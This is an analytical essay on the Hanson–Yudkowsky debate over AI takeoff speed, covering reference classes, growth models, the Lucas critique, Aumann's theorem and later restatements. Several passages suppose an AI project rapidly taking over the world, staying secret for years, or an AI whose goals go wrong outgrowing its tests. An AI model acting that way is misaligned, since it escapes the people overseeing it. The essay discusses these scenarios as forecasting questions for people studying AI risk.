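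Whether two things are similar therefore depends on the purpose of the comparison. If a hammer and a mask have the same texture and color balance, the resemblance is superficial for someone packing a toolbox but deep for someone choosing wall art. Hanson thought people should ask how useful an abstraction was for the question at hand, not whether it was deep. He recommended analyzing the creation of machine minds with the abstractions economists use to study innovation and growth. In those terms, he thought it was relevantly similar to the arrival of humans, farming and industry.

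Yudkowsky replied the next day in "Whence Your Abstractions?" He argued that an abstraction draws a boundary around a set of things and implies that they should be grouped together when making predictions. To apply the word "singularity" to brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI was therefore, in his view, "very nearly to finish your thesis right there".

He contrasted two ways of predicting that Socrates will die if he drinks hemlock. One is to place Socrates in the class of humans, who have died after drinking it in the past. The other is to know that hemlock contains coniine, which disrupts the connection between nerves and muscles, and that Socrates has ordinary nerves and muscles. Someone who knew enough chemistry could make the second prediction without having seen anyone drink hemlock.

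Yudkowsky then returned to Hanson's claim that how hard a hammer is to carry in a toolbox depends on its volume and mass, and argued that shape matters too. A thin metal pin ten feet long has very little volume but would be extremely annoying to pack. People agree with this at once because they can picture trying to fit the pin in. Yudkowsky concluded that people choose their abstractions by imagining causes, so even an outside view begins with an inside view of which features matter. He also noticed that none of Hanson's examples predicted anything about a hammer by comparing it with other objects, which is how Hanson wanted to make predictions about AI.

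Yudkowsky was right that choosing an abstraction takes some causal theory. But people can easily picture the pin because they have packed many bags. Nobody had comparable experience with machines that redesign themselves, so a causal picture of one could leave out something as important as shape without anybody noticing. Hanson answered that thousands of researchers had spent decades using his abstractions to understand how systems grow as their knowledge grows, so the abstractions were not an arbitrary list of past events.

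### Test near, apply far

Hanson turned this answer into a rule on 3 December in "Test Near, Apply Far". Inventing new theories is far too easy, he wrote, so people should test them on familiar subjects before relying on them for unfamiliar ones. If an astronomer proposes a new kind of matter to explain the huge voids in the distant universe, other astronomers should ask where they might find or make it nearby. A company that doubts whether prediction markets work should try them on questions it can settle soon, not on questions about the distant future.

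Yudkowsky asked how Hanson would have predicted the rise of human intelligence using only abstractions that someone could have tested beforehand. Hanson said it was hard to know what evidence an observer at the time would have had, and that some might not have had enough to make a decent prediction. This concession is important because the rise of humans is one of the events in his own growth series.

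The industrial revolution would probably have caused the same trouble. Malthus's theory of population, which Kremer later built on, dates from 1798 and described most of history up to then fairly well. But it soon failed in the industrializing countries, where output grew faster than population for generations. An economist in 1800 who relied on the best-tested theory would have missed the change that had already begun. An economist with an untested theory might have done better, but most untested theories would also have been wrong, and nobody could have known which one to trust.

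### Many abstractions fit the same history

Yudkowsky's reply of 4 December, "Underconstrained Abstractions", raised the problem that several abstractions can fit the same past equally well and still lead to different predictions about the future. Testing doesn't remove this problem.

He took an example from economists' work on endogenous growth, which tries to explain where improvements in productivity come from instead of taking them as given. One well-known model assumes that people create new ideas by combining old ones. If they combine three at a time, *N* existing ideas allow

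$$\frac{N!}{3!\,(N-3)!}$$

combinations. A hundred ideas give 161,700 of them, and a thousand give about 166 million. No society could explore so many, so in this model progress depends on how many people are looking for ideas, not on how many ideas there are.

Yudkowsky pointed out that the rest of the model uses only this conclusion. If people combined ideas two at a time, a thousand ideas would still give 499,500 combinations and the model would fit the data just as well, so a good fit is no evidence that ideas come from combining three others. He also doubted the conclusion, since his friends in venture capital would have laughed at an unlimited supply of really good ideas.

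Moore's law has the same problem. One could describe it as growth in computing power over time, as a return on ever-larger investments in factories and research, or as the output of researchers who think at a certain speed. All three fit the same historical figures, because time passed, investment rose and researchers' brains stayed the same. But they imply different outcomes if the researchers started thinking a hundred times as fast.

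Even a correct description of the past may not settle how to apply it to the future. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec carefully estimated the brain's computing power and used Moore's law to predict when computers would match it. According to Yudkowsky, Moravec paid much less attention to whether an AI would need the same amount. His calculations implied that AI would arrive by about 2008, but it had not, even though supercomputers were more powerful by then than he had predicted.

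Hanson asked what followed from this, and whether Yudkowsky thought economics was useless as a source of abstractions. Yudkowsky said he was only asking Hanson to examine his own abstractions as critically as other people's, not singling out growth theory. Hanson answered that he had asked for theories to be vetted, which was a lower standard than verifying them.

Yudkowsky then asked Hanson to suppose that computers had been able to run human-level researchers since 1970. He asked whether Moore's law would have gone any faster, and which vetted abstractions could answer that. Hanson pointed to his own paper, "Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence". Yudkowsky read it and objected that it didn't mention minds that think faster than people. "How many new assumptions, exactly, are fatal?" he asked. If Hanson could add machine workers to a standard model and still call it vetted, Yudkowsky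 wanted to know why he himself couldn't add faster researchers.

Hanson said that economists' simplest models treat labor as a single quantity, which combines the number of workers with their hours, speed and training. Yudkowsky thought that this hid an important difference between having more workers and having faster ones, since nine women can't have a baby in one month. He argued that a company whose new processors are a hundred times as fast can run the same researchers a hundred times as fast, run a hundred times as many, or do a mixture of both. It would choose whatever worked best, so the effect on research should be at least as large as speeding up time by a factor of a hundred. Hanson agreed that a model could reasonably treat researchers' speed separately.

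That argument works only if everything else in research speeds up too. Experiments and factories don't run faster just because the people planning them think faster. Cotra's estimate for 2026 is that about ten times as much research labor came with only twice the progress.

But Yudkowsky's complaint about double standards was justified, and it also applies to Hanson's growth series. The debate book lists both the series and the paper on machine intelligence as unpublished manuscripts. Economists had tested growth theory mainly on modern economies, not on a sequence that joins the brain sizes of fossil animals to the output of farms and factories. Hanson built it himself, much as Yudkowsky built his history of optimization.

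In 2010, when the argument resumed in the comments under Yudkowsky's *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, Hanson agreed that inside and outside views were the ends of a continuum. Outside views use abstractions that stay close to widely known features, while inside views use more internal ones and longer chains of inference. He suggested comparing abstractions openly by their reliability and past record. Yudkowsky preferred to list the events that people offer as evidence, remove labels such as "growth mode", and see how much the bare facts seem to imply about AI. He thought farming implied very little. EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* notes that people use the two terms in several senses, and cites a 2021 proposal by Daniel Kokotajlo to replace them with less ambiguous ones.

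### The Lucas critique

In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky supported his position with work from Hanson's own field, economics. Robert Lucas had argued in 1976 that even a statistical pattern that has held for many years can break down when people change the conditions that produced it.

Lucas was writing about the Phillips curve, which describes a trade-off between inflation and unemployment. In the years when economists first observed it, unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, so governments seemed able to get more jobs by accepting somewhat higher inflation. When the United States tried this, the trade-off got worse, and by the mid-1970s the country had both high inflation and high unemployment.

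A common explanation is that the trade-off depends on surprise. In a simple version,

$$u = u^* - b\,(\pi - \pi^e)$$

where *u* is unemployment, *u*\* is its usual level, *π* is inflation, *π*<sup>*e*</sup> is the inflation that people expect, and *b* sets how strongly surprises matter. Suppose the usual level is 6%, *b* is 0.5, and everyone correctly expects inflation of 2%. If inflation rises to 5% while workers are still accepting raises based on 2%, labor becomes cheap for employers, who hire more people, and unemployment falls to 4.5%. Once workers expect 5%, they ask for larger raises. Unemployment goes back to 6%, and inflation is still 5%.

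The old curve accurately described a period when expectations were fairly stable, but trying to use it changed those expectations. Lucas concluded that to predict a new policy's effects, economists should model things the policy won't change, such as what people want and what technology allows. Economists call these the "microfoundations" of a model.

Yudkowsky saw Moore's law as another Phillips curve. He had once asked Kurzweil why his chart continued the same trend after machines became far more powerful than brains. Kurzweil answered on the spot that superintelligence would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky thought this reversed cause and effect, because the trend depended on who was designing the chips.

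He showed how far the opposite extrapolation could go. Suppose that human researchers double the speed of computers every 18 months, and that the researchers themselves then start running on the computers. The first doubling takes 18 months, but the researchers now think twice as fast, so the next takes nine months and the one after that four and a half. The total for infinitely many doublings is 36 months. If the researchers move to faster computers continuously instead of waiting for each doubling, the equation is

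$$\frac{dx}{dt} = e^{x}$$

where *x* is the thinking time that they have accumulated and *e*<sup>*x*</sup> is the speed of their computers. Starting from *x* = 0, the speed at time *t* is 1/(1 − *t*), which becomes infinite at *t* = 1, or after about 26 months.

Yudkowsky did not accept this as a forecast, but he thought it gave an important hint about the direction of the change. Minds running a million times as fast as ours would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and the time from Socrates to Alan Turing would pass in about 21 hours. It would be odd to expect them to still need 18 months to develop their next computer. The example is persuasive about design work but less so about manufacturing, since a chip factory can take years to build however quickly its designers think.

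Yudkowsky also acknowledged that his approach relied on quantities nobody can directly measure, such as the "difficulty" of the next chip or the "knowledge" of its designers, and that other hidden quantities might give entirely different answers. He conceded that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data and leave a lot of room for error. Hanson, who read a draft, defended his model of an economy of emulations by saying that modelers can hardly avoid leaving factors out of a formal model, and that doing so doesn't mean they think those factors are negligible. Yudkowsky agreed, but thought this omission made the growth forecast too low, because the model allowed for more minds but not for faster, larger or better-designed ones, each of which should raise growth further.

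The Lucas critique is a vetted abstraction by Hanson's standard, since economists have argued over it and applied it for decades. It is a good reason to distrust any trend that depends on human researchers once machines replace them, but it doesn't show what will stay constant instead. Yudkowsky needed to know how much harder it becomes to improve a mind as the mind gets better, and his evidence came from evolution and human engineers.

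The critique is also weaker against Hanson's growth series than against Moore's law. The causes of growth changed at each of his jumps, yet the jumps were similar in size, so the pattern might survive another change of causes. Yudkowsky had asked in 2008 why the jumps had been similar and whether the same causes still applied. Hanson had some ideas about what caused each jump, but none explained why growth should speed up by a factor of 150 or 250 rather than 10 or 1,000.

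The similarity could be a coincidence. Suppose a jump could be anywhere from 10-fold to 1,000-fold, with sizes spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Three jumps would then fall within a factor of about 1.7 of one another, as Hanson's do, about 4% of the time. For farming and industry alone, the chance would be about 22%. Most of the evidence for a stable pattern therefore comes from the jump between animal brains and human hunters, which is the most speculative of the three.

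## Why neither accepted the other's reference class

By December 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky had each explained their precedents at length, but neither had adopted the other's. On 10 December, in "What Core Argument?", Hanson challenged Yudkowsky's view that the right comparisons were the origin of life and the origin of human minds, asking "why should we accept this reference?" Yudkowsky had in effect been asking the same question about Hanson's precedents, farming and industry, since June.

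### The last posts of 2008

Hanson had started to wrap up on 7 December because the discussion had taken more time than he had. He thought Yudkowsky was proposing far more growth in capability than historical trends suggested, which he put at over twenty orders of magnitude in roughly a week. That is about sixty doublings, or one every two or three hours. Hanson said hardly any AI researchers or growth economists would estimate anything like it.

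Yudkowsky said the figure didn't sound right. He pictured some years of work to bring an AI to a critical point, then an improvement of two to six orders of magnitude before it had nanotechnology (manufacturing at the scale of molecules), and more growth after that. The next day, in "What I Think, If Not Why", he added that his core argument would hold even if takeoff took two years instead of one week. Ten days earlier he had defined "fast" as weeks or hours. Hanson pointed out that if such an AI became visible after one year, the world might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought a project could stay secret for two years, though with difficulty.

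In "True Sources of Disagreement," Yudkowsky guessed at why he and Hanson disagreed. He wrote that Hanson's models were full of "little black boxes" that behaved like people but cost less to build. In his view, the world had "shattered" with the first replicator and again with human intelligence, and he could not make himself believe that it would fail to do so a third time, when minds changed in size, design and speed all at once. He was rejecting Hanson's models on the basis of his own reference class, so a reader who doubted that class had no reason to share his disbelief.

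Hanson found it odd to hear that economists assume too much humanity, since people usually complain of the opposite. Economists routinely assume agents who live forever, know everything and make no mental mistakes, so to a first approximation they can't tell whether the agents in their models are humans or AIs. Hanson said the models already covered larger and better-designed minds as "mind parts" that firms could improve and sell. He and Yudkowsky had been debating exactly how easily anyone could improve those parts. This seems right, but it also means the models could not settle the debate, because they need an estimate of that ease as an input.

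Hanson and Yudkowsky discussed using Hanson's colleague Garett Jones, an economist who studied intelligence and growth, as a referee. But Jones would have judged which cases were alike by the standards of economics, and Yudkowsky said he would not necessarily trust a profession that had dealt only with humans.

A separate quarrel over Yudkowsky's plan for a friendly AI made the debate more heated. Hanson described the plan as building "a God to rule us all" and said that other people would see it as an act of war. Yudkowsky answered that the AI should act on what humanity as a whole would want after reflection, not on its programmers' values. Hanson thought Yudkowsky would still be making that choice for everyone else. Yudkowsky suspected that emotional resistance arising from this quarrel was adding to their disagreement about forecasts, and he acknowledged that others could suspect him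 of it too.

### Why disagreeing was a problem

Hanson and Yudkowsky had more trouble than most people in leaving a disagreement unresolved after six months of argument, because both accepted a theorem that Robert Aumann published in 1976. It says that if two people start with the same prior probabilities, update them correctly on their evidence, and have common knowledge of their current probabilities for some event, those probabilities must be equal. "Common knowledge" means that each knows the other's probability, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. The theorem holds even if the two have seen quite different evidence and don't share it.

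Yudkowsky explained the mechanism with a coin in "The Mechanics of Disagreement". Your evidence makes it 80% likely that a fair coin came up heads, which is odds of 4:1, and you say so. Another careful reasoner, who has separate evidence, takes your odds into account and replies that the probability of heads is now 25%, or odds of 1:3. Getting from 4:1 to 1:3 takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1:12, so you can infer how strong the other person's evidence is and should move to 25% as well.

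This depends on trust. Suppose the other person thinks you are overconfident and counts your evidence as only 2:1. Their reply of 25% then implies that their own evidence is just 1:6. If you still count yours as 4:1, the combined odds are 4:6, or 40%. (The printed post gives 57%, which doesn't follow from its own numbers.) You now disagree about the coin because you disagree about how reliable you are. Yudkowsky thought that arguments at this level trail off into "psychoanalysis and noise".

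Yudkowsky listed three justifications people give for a lasting disagreement: the other side's arguments are plainly flawed, the other side isn't considering my arguments, or the other side trusts itself too much. He noted that creationists say all three about scientists. Hanson had argued in a paper with the economist Tyler Cowen that typical disagreements are not honest. He added that if you believed your opponent would keep disagreeing only when you plainly had one of these faults, you would take their continued disagreement as evidence against you and back down.

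Neither man changed his position, and Aumann's agreement theorem doesn't show which of them should have. The theorem assumes a shared prior, and a large part of anyone's prior is their judgment of which events are similar. Hanson had formed his judgment through years of work on the economics of growth, and Yudkowsky through years of thinking about how minds might work. Neither could convey that judgment to the other as a single number, as one can with evidence about a coin.

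### One event, many classes

Philosophers had known about the underlying difficulty since the nineteenth century. The logician John Venn imagined that nine in ten Englishmen suffer from living in Madeira, while nine in ten people with consumption benefit from it. Both statistics are correct and apply to John Smith, an Englishman with consumption, but the first implies that he should avoid Madeira and the second that he should live there.

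Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest reference class for which reliable statistics exist. For Smith, that would be Englishmen with consumption, if a doctor had treated enough of them. The narrowest class for Hanson and Yudkowsky's question was machines that can redesign themselves, but it had no members in 2008 and so provided no statistics.

The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that the problem affects nearly every account of probability, not only those that define it as a frequency. He suggested treating conditional probabilities as basic. On that view, the question "How likely is a local takeoff?" is incomplete without a description, such as "given that this is a new growth mode" or "given that this is a new source of designs". Estimates based on different descriptions then don't contradict each other, but someone deciding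 what to do about AI still has to choose which description to act on.

Hanson and Yudkowsky chose different reference classes because they measured different things. Hanson measured output, by which farming is one of the largest events in history and the first replicator was too small to notice. Yudkowsky measured the ability to find good designs, so he treated the first replicator as the starting point and farming as mostly a way to provide more food for the same brains. Their forecasts differed largely because each measure led to a different set of past events for comparison.

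A small calculation shows by how much. Take the four events whose winners the two men discussed most, and ask of each whether the first line to make the change ended up with nearly everything. By Hanson's account the answer is yes for the first replicator and for humans, and no for farming and industry. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of another "yes", after *s* of them in *n* cases, as

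$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

| Reference class | Members | Winner took nearly everything | Estimate for the next case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps in growth made by humans | Farming, industry | 0 of 2 | 25% |
| Jumps in growth, including the rise of humans | Humans, farming, industry | 1 of 3 | 40% |
| All four events | First replicator, humans, farming, industry | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| New sources of designs | First replicator, humans | 2 of 2 | 75% |

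Neither man made these estimates. Hanson stressed that the gains had become more equal each time, which would lower his number, and Yudkowsky did not want to take a number from his list. Still, the estimate triples with no new facts and no change of method.

The entries in the table are also open to argument. Hanson said in 2011 that the spread of farming had been "more like a fifty–fifty split" between farmers who expanded and locals who copied or interbred with them. The DNA evidence from Europe looks much more lopsided. If farming counts as a "yes", the estimate for all three growth jumps rises from 40% to 60%. A forecaster with hundreds of cases could check which class had predicted better in the past, but with only two or three, reclassifying one event matters as much as anything else in the argument.

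Yudkowsky faced a version of the same problem in "Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc." He described a man who put his odds of winning the lottery at fifty-fifty because he would either win or not, which gave one ticket as much weight as all the others combined. Yudkowsky thought that people who found a one-week takeoff incredible were making a similar mistake, because times that feel normal to humans are a small part of all possible times. He mentioned a scale running from the Planck time, roughly the shortest interval with any meaning in physics, to the age of the universe. The range from a week to a century covers fewer than four of that scale's roughly 61 powers of ten, so an even spread across them would give that range a chance of only about 6%.

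But spreading probability evenly over the same scale would also put more than half of it on takeoffs shorter than a nanosecond, the time a 2 GHz processor takes to complete two cycles. Yudkowsky did call this "a pretty naive version" of the argument. Hanson compared himself to the woman in the Monty Python sketch who agrees to give up her liver after hearing how vast the universe is. Choosing a sensible scale, like choosing a sensible reference class, requires some knowledge of how AI works.

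### Reference class tennis

Yudkowsky called this kind of dispute "reference class tennis" in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, his 2010 reply to a LessWrong contributor called taw. Taw's post "Reference class of the unclassreferenceable" had argued that belief in the Singularity belongs with all the other beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil, which by taw's count had come true 0% of the time. Hanson's class gave a very different forecast. Yudkowsky said that if he were to play, he would pick huge changes in the nature of optimization. He would conclude from that class that anyone who expects things to go on much as before will end up looking "pathetically overconservative".

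Yudkowsky did not want to argue over reference classes, because people could find a precedent for any outcome after the fact. They could say that a local takeoff had been like the origin of life and unlike farming, or that a shared economic acceleration had been like farming and unlike the origin of life. If nothing happened, they could compare the predictions to the prophecies of Daniel.

Yudkowsky's best argument concerned when to stop collecting evidence. He imagined a student who had planned to finish three assignments 10, 9 and 10 days early but finished them 1, 1 and 2 days early. The student now promises to finish the next one 8 days early. A forecaster who has seen hundreds of such cases can predict one day early, ignore the student's reasons why this time is different, and offer a bet. The forecaster also has evidence, from studies of homework and Christmas shopping, that listening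 to those reasons makes predictions worse. One might extract a forecast from Hanson's four growth modes too, but they don't show that considering further arguments would make that forecast worse.

Hanson protested in the comments that he had put far more time into Yudkowsky's arguments than most people had, and that his replies had "consisted of a lot more than just projecting a new growth jump". Yudkowsky conceded that Hanson did not usually try to end the argument, but maintained that he had done so in the June 2008 post, where he warned readers to expect "excuses" and suggested that people take inside views partly to show off. Another commenter defended Hanson, arguing that expecting a kind of evidence to be weak is different from refusing to hear it. On the whole, the record supports Hanson, because he spent most of the debate on leaks, standards, Engelbart and the role of content, which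 he could not have addressed by dividing doubling times.

The comments also contain a short example of reference class tennis. Hanson thought previous contact between peoples was the obvious reference class for meeting aliens. Yudkowsky asked why Hanson didn't extend the trend toward more peaceful contact as technology advanced, given that he expected AIs to trade with humans for much the same reason. Yudkowsky thought people were searching for a class that supported a conclusion they had already reached.

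By 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, wanted people to stop saying "outside view". He listed eight things he had heard people call by that name. Forecasting from a reference class was only one of them, and others included extending a trend, deferring to experts, and doubting an idea because it sounds weird. He thought these were often reasonable methods that owed their prestige to experiments on something else. Yudkowsky replied that people would just relabel whatever they were doing as "reference class forecasting". He proposed that if the new case differs from the members of the class more than they differ from one another, the forecaster is only drawing an analogy.

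The test is useful for homework but doesn't help much here. More varied classes are easier to join, and a self-copying molecule and a human mind have so little in common that AI easily qualifies as a third member of Yudkowsky's own class. The test also requires a measure of difference, and the two men had been unable to agree on one.

### The debate at Jane Street

At the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky told the audience that his and Hanson's failure to agree was "really quite embarrassing", and cited Aumann. He reduced the dispute to whether the next big thing would look more like the rise of human intelligence or more like the industrial revolution. The motion used Hanson's precedents for comparison. It held that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first movers in farming and industry had.

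Hanson compared the idea of an AI taking over from somebody's basement to a James Bond villain, or to Captain Nemo inventing a whole submarine technology with a few helpers. He said that in real life, isolated groups don't out-invent the rest of the world. Yudkowsky answered that he also had a real example, since humans had beaten all other species. Hanson replied, as he had in 2008, that humans had been unable to share what they had with other species.

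Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what intelligence is. Hanson, who had already compared minds to cities, thought the word worked like "betterness", a name for thousands of small advantages. Yudkowsky thought intelligence was more like a car, a machine with a design and a function. Each comparison again assumed most of its author's conclusion, since Hanson's implied that improvements would have to come from many people over a long time, while Yudkowsky's implied that one workshop might build something far better than anyone else's.

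Both men gave some ground. Hanson said at the start that there was a chance Yudkowsky was right and that somebody ought to be working on it. Later he described a scenario of his own that fitted Yudkowsky's fears. A brain emulation is useless until it is right, and then it works as well as a person. If computers were already cheap when one team solved the last problem, that team could suddenly run a great many fast workers. Hanson considered this unlikely because he thought computing would probably still be expensive at that point. The scenario was still a concession, because it put a sharp threshold into the technology he most expected.

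Yudkowsky admitted that his argument from chimpanzees was reasoning from one sample, though he thought the same was true of nearly everything either of them had said. He also separated two questions that he thought Hanson kept conflating: whether a far more powerful mind was possible, and whether a single project would get to it first. They agreed on much of the first. Hanson had "no doubt" that someone could take over the world with the right room-sized object from a thousand years in the future, and thought a phone-sized one would probably be enough.

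Before the debate, 45 audience members sided with Yudkowsky and 40 with Hanson. Afterward, 32 sided with Yudkowsky and 33 with Hanson. The clearest effect was that 20 fewer people had an opinion, and Hanson told them, "You should be undecided." He also noted that contrarians usually "win" such events, so the change in who led is weak evidence about the arguments.

In "Debating Yudkowsky", published a few days after the Jane Street debate, Hanson explained how he interpreted the rise of humans, the one event on both lists. He thought that whatever first set humans apart had made their population grow faster but had not immediately let them support a larger one, and that the same was true of farming and industry. He attributed all three jumps to better ways of spreading innovations, and concluded that any improvements in the human brain must have mainly helped innovations spread. At Jane Street,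 Yudkowsky had described the rise of humans as a new architecture that could produce in hours what had once taken evolution millions of years. They could not use this event to decide between their reference classes, because each had already interpreted it as a member of his own.

### What each man kept

In a 2012 comment, Yudkowsky was still complaining that for Hanson "the one true analogy" was to the industrial and farming revolutions, and that he had never been able to persuade Hanson otherwise. He said he had better conversations with Nick Bostrom, because the two would suppose that somebody took a particular step and then work out what would happen.

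Hanson's answer, "Foom Debate, Again", came in February 2013 and is probably the most careful statement of his position. He treated the earlier transitions as only "a useful, if weak, data-driven prior" about how often such events happen, what causes them and how unequal the gains are, and he denied that any hidden law required the next transition to resemble them. He granted that an AI's ability to change its own design would be a new factor. But many dozens of factors had come and gone over the last few million years, and growth had jumped only three times, so he argued that one more factor was unlikely to set off an explosion without a special reason to expect it.

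If there were sixty factors, say, the base rate would be 5%. Yudkowsky could reply that "factors affecting growth" is too broad a class, and that very few of them changed what kind of mind did the inventing. Hanson anticipated this objection, writing that the whole matter came down to Yudkowsky's judgment about what counts as a "basic" change, and that the literature on economic growth was the best place to train such judgments. This is a reasonable argument for his class, but it will mostly persuade people who already think the subject is economic growth.

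Around 2018, after the argument over AlphaGo Zero, Hanson described the old debate in more neutral terms. In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, he wrote that he and Yudkowsky had disagreed about how "lumpy" AI progress would be, meaning how much of it would come in a few big steps. This framing was an improvement because people can measure lumpiness in many technologies without first deciding whether AI resembles farming or the origin of life.

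Hanson also kept the growth series, but with looser numbers. In 2008 he had spoken of a transition in the next century that would take a few years, after which the economy would double every week to month. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a critical reply to his 2023 restatement, quotes him as expecting a transition "sometime in the next few centuries" that lasts roughly a decade, after which the economy might double "every few months or faster". He had once leaned toward emulations as the cause, but now thought the most likely cause was AI, perhaps as emulations but perhaps in "more alien forms".

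According to the same reply, Hanson also thought that a decade would give ordinary testing plenty of time to reveal an AI whose goals had gone wrong. That doesn't follow from the series, because a change in the world economy could take ten years and still include a few months in which one system outgrew its tests.

Hanson had a separate argument for doubting a local takeoff. In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), he says that very lumpy advances, technologies that improve abilities across the board, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long are each quite rare. If each had a 10% chance and they were independent, all three would occur together one time in a thousand. A reader objected that the first two seem correlated, because an AI able to improve itself would probably also advance in jumps. If those two always occurred together, the chance of all three would be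 one in a hundred.

In 2019 Hanson told the research group AI Impacts that it was too early to put much effort into AI risk, because people would know more later and could use the resources elsewhere (*Conversation with Robin Hanson*). In *Why not wait on AI risk?* (2022), he remarked that he had once been part of the conversation but that nobody in it had engaged him for years. He had also found another reference class, which consists of past fears rather than jumps in growth. *Robin Hanson asks "Why Not Wait On AI Risk?"* quotes him as saying that people had often expressed similar concerns about letting in too many foreigners, or about giving the young too much freedom to question traditions. This class is rather like taw's and has the same weakness, since the record of earlier fears contains no information about what is different this time.

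The lack of engagement did not last. *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate*, from 2024, records that Hanson's opponent in a later debate meant it to be the authoritative follow-up to the 2008 one. The opponent had practiced by trying to argue Hanson's side convincingly, but found he still hadn't anticipated some of Hanson's answers, because Hanson's position rested on so many connected beliefs. This somewhat further supports Hanson's complaint that he had never relied on one projection.

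Yudkowsky changed his mind about the mechanism more than about the precedents. In 2008 he had said that self-improvement made AI comparable to nothing since the first replicator. After AlphaGo Zero he wrote, as Hanson quotes him, that "you don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM". That change puts more weight on the rise of humans, who outran every other species without being able to rewrite their brains. He was still using that precedent in 2021, when Paul Christiano told him it would be crazy for a project to spend a hundred million dollars and then take over the world. Yudkowsky asked whether that wasn't a fair description of how humans arose. Christiano replied that it didn't describe them at all, because nobody had spent any money on research.

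Yudkowsky also said in 2021 that later events had borne him out better than Hanson, but the mixed record of their forecasts only partly supports this. Their disagreement has grown since 2008, when Hanson put the chance of a sudden takeover by one hand-coded AI at under 1% and Yudkowsky's estimate at over 10%. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* put their current estimates of the chance of AI doom, a broader outcome, at under 1% for Hanson and over 99% for Yudkowsky.

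In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A critic whose comments appear with *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a defense of the book, argued that its case still needs "some kind of radical" discontinuity, even if not the classic intelligence explosion. Without one, the critic thought the book's conclusion was perhaps plausible but could not see how it was certain. If AI keeps improving gradually until it surpasses people, researchers can test their methods on a series of ever stronger systems. Those earlier systems may be a better guide to the next one than either the shift to farming or the first replicator.
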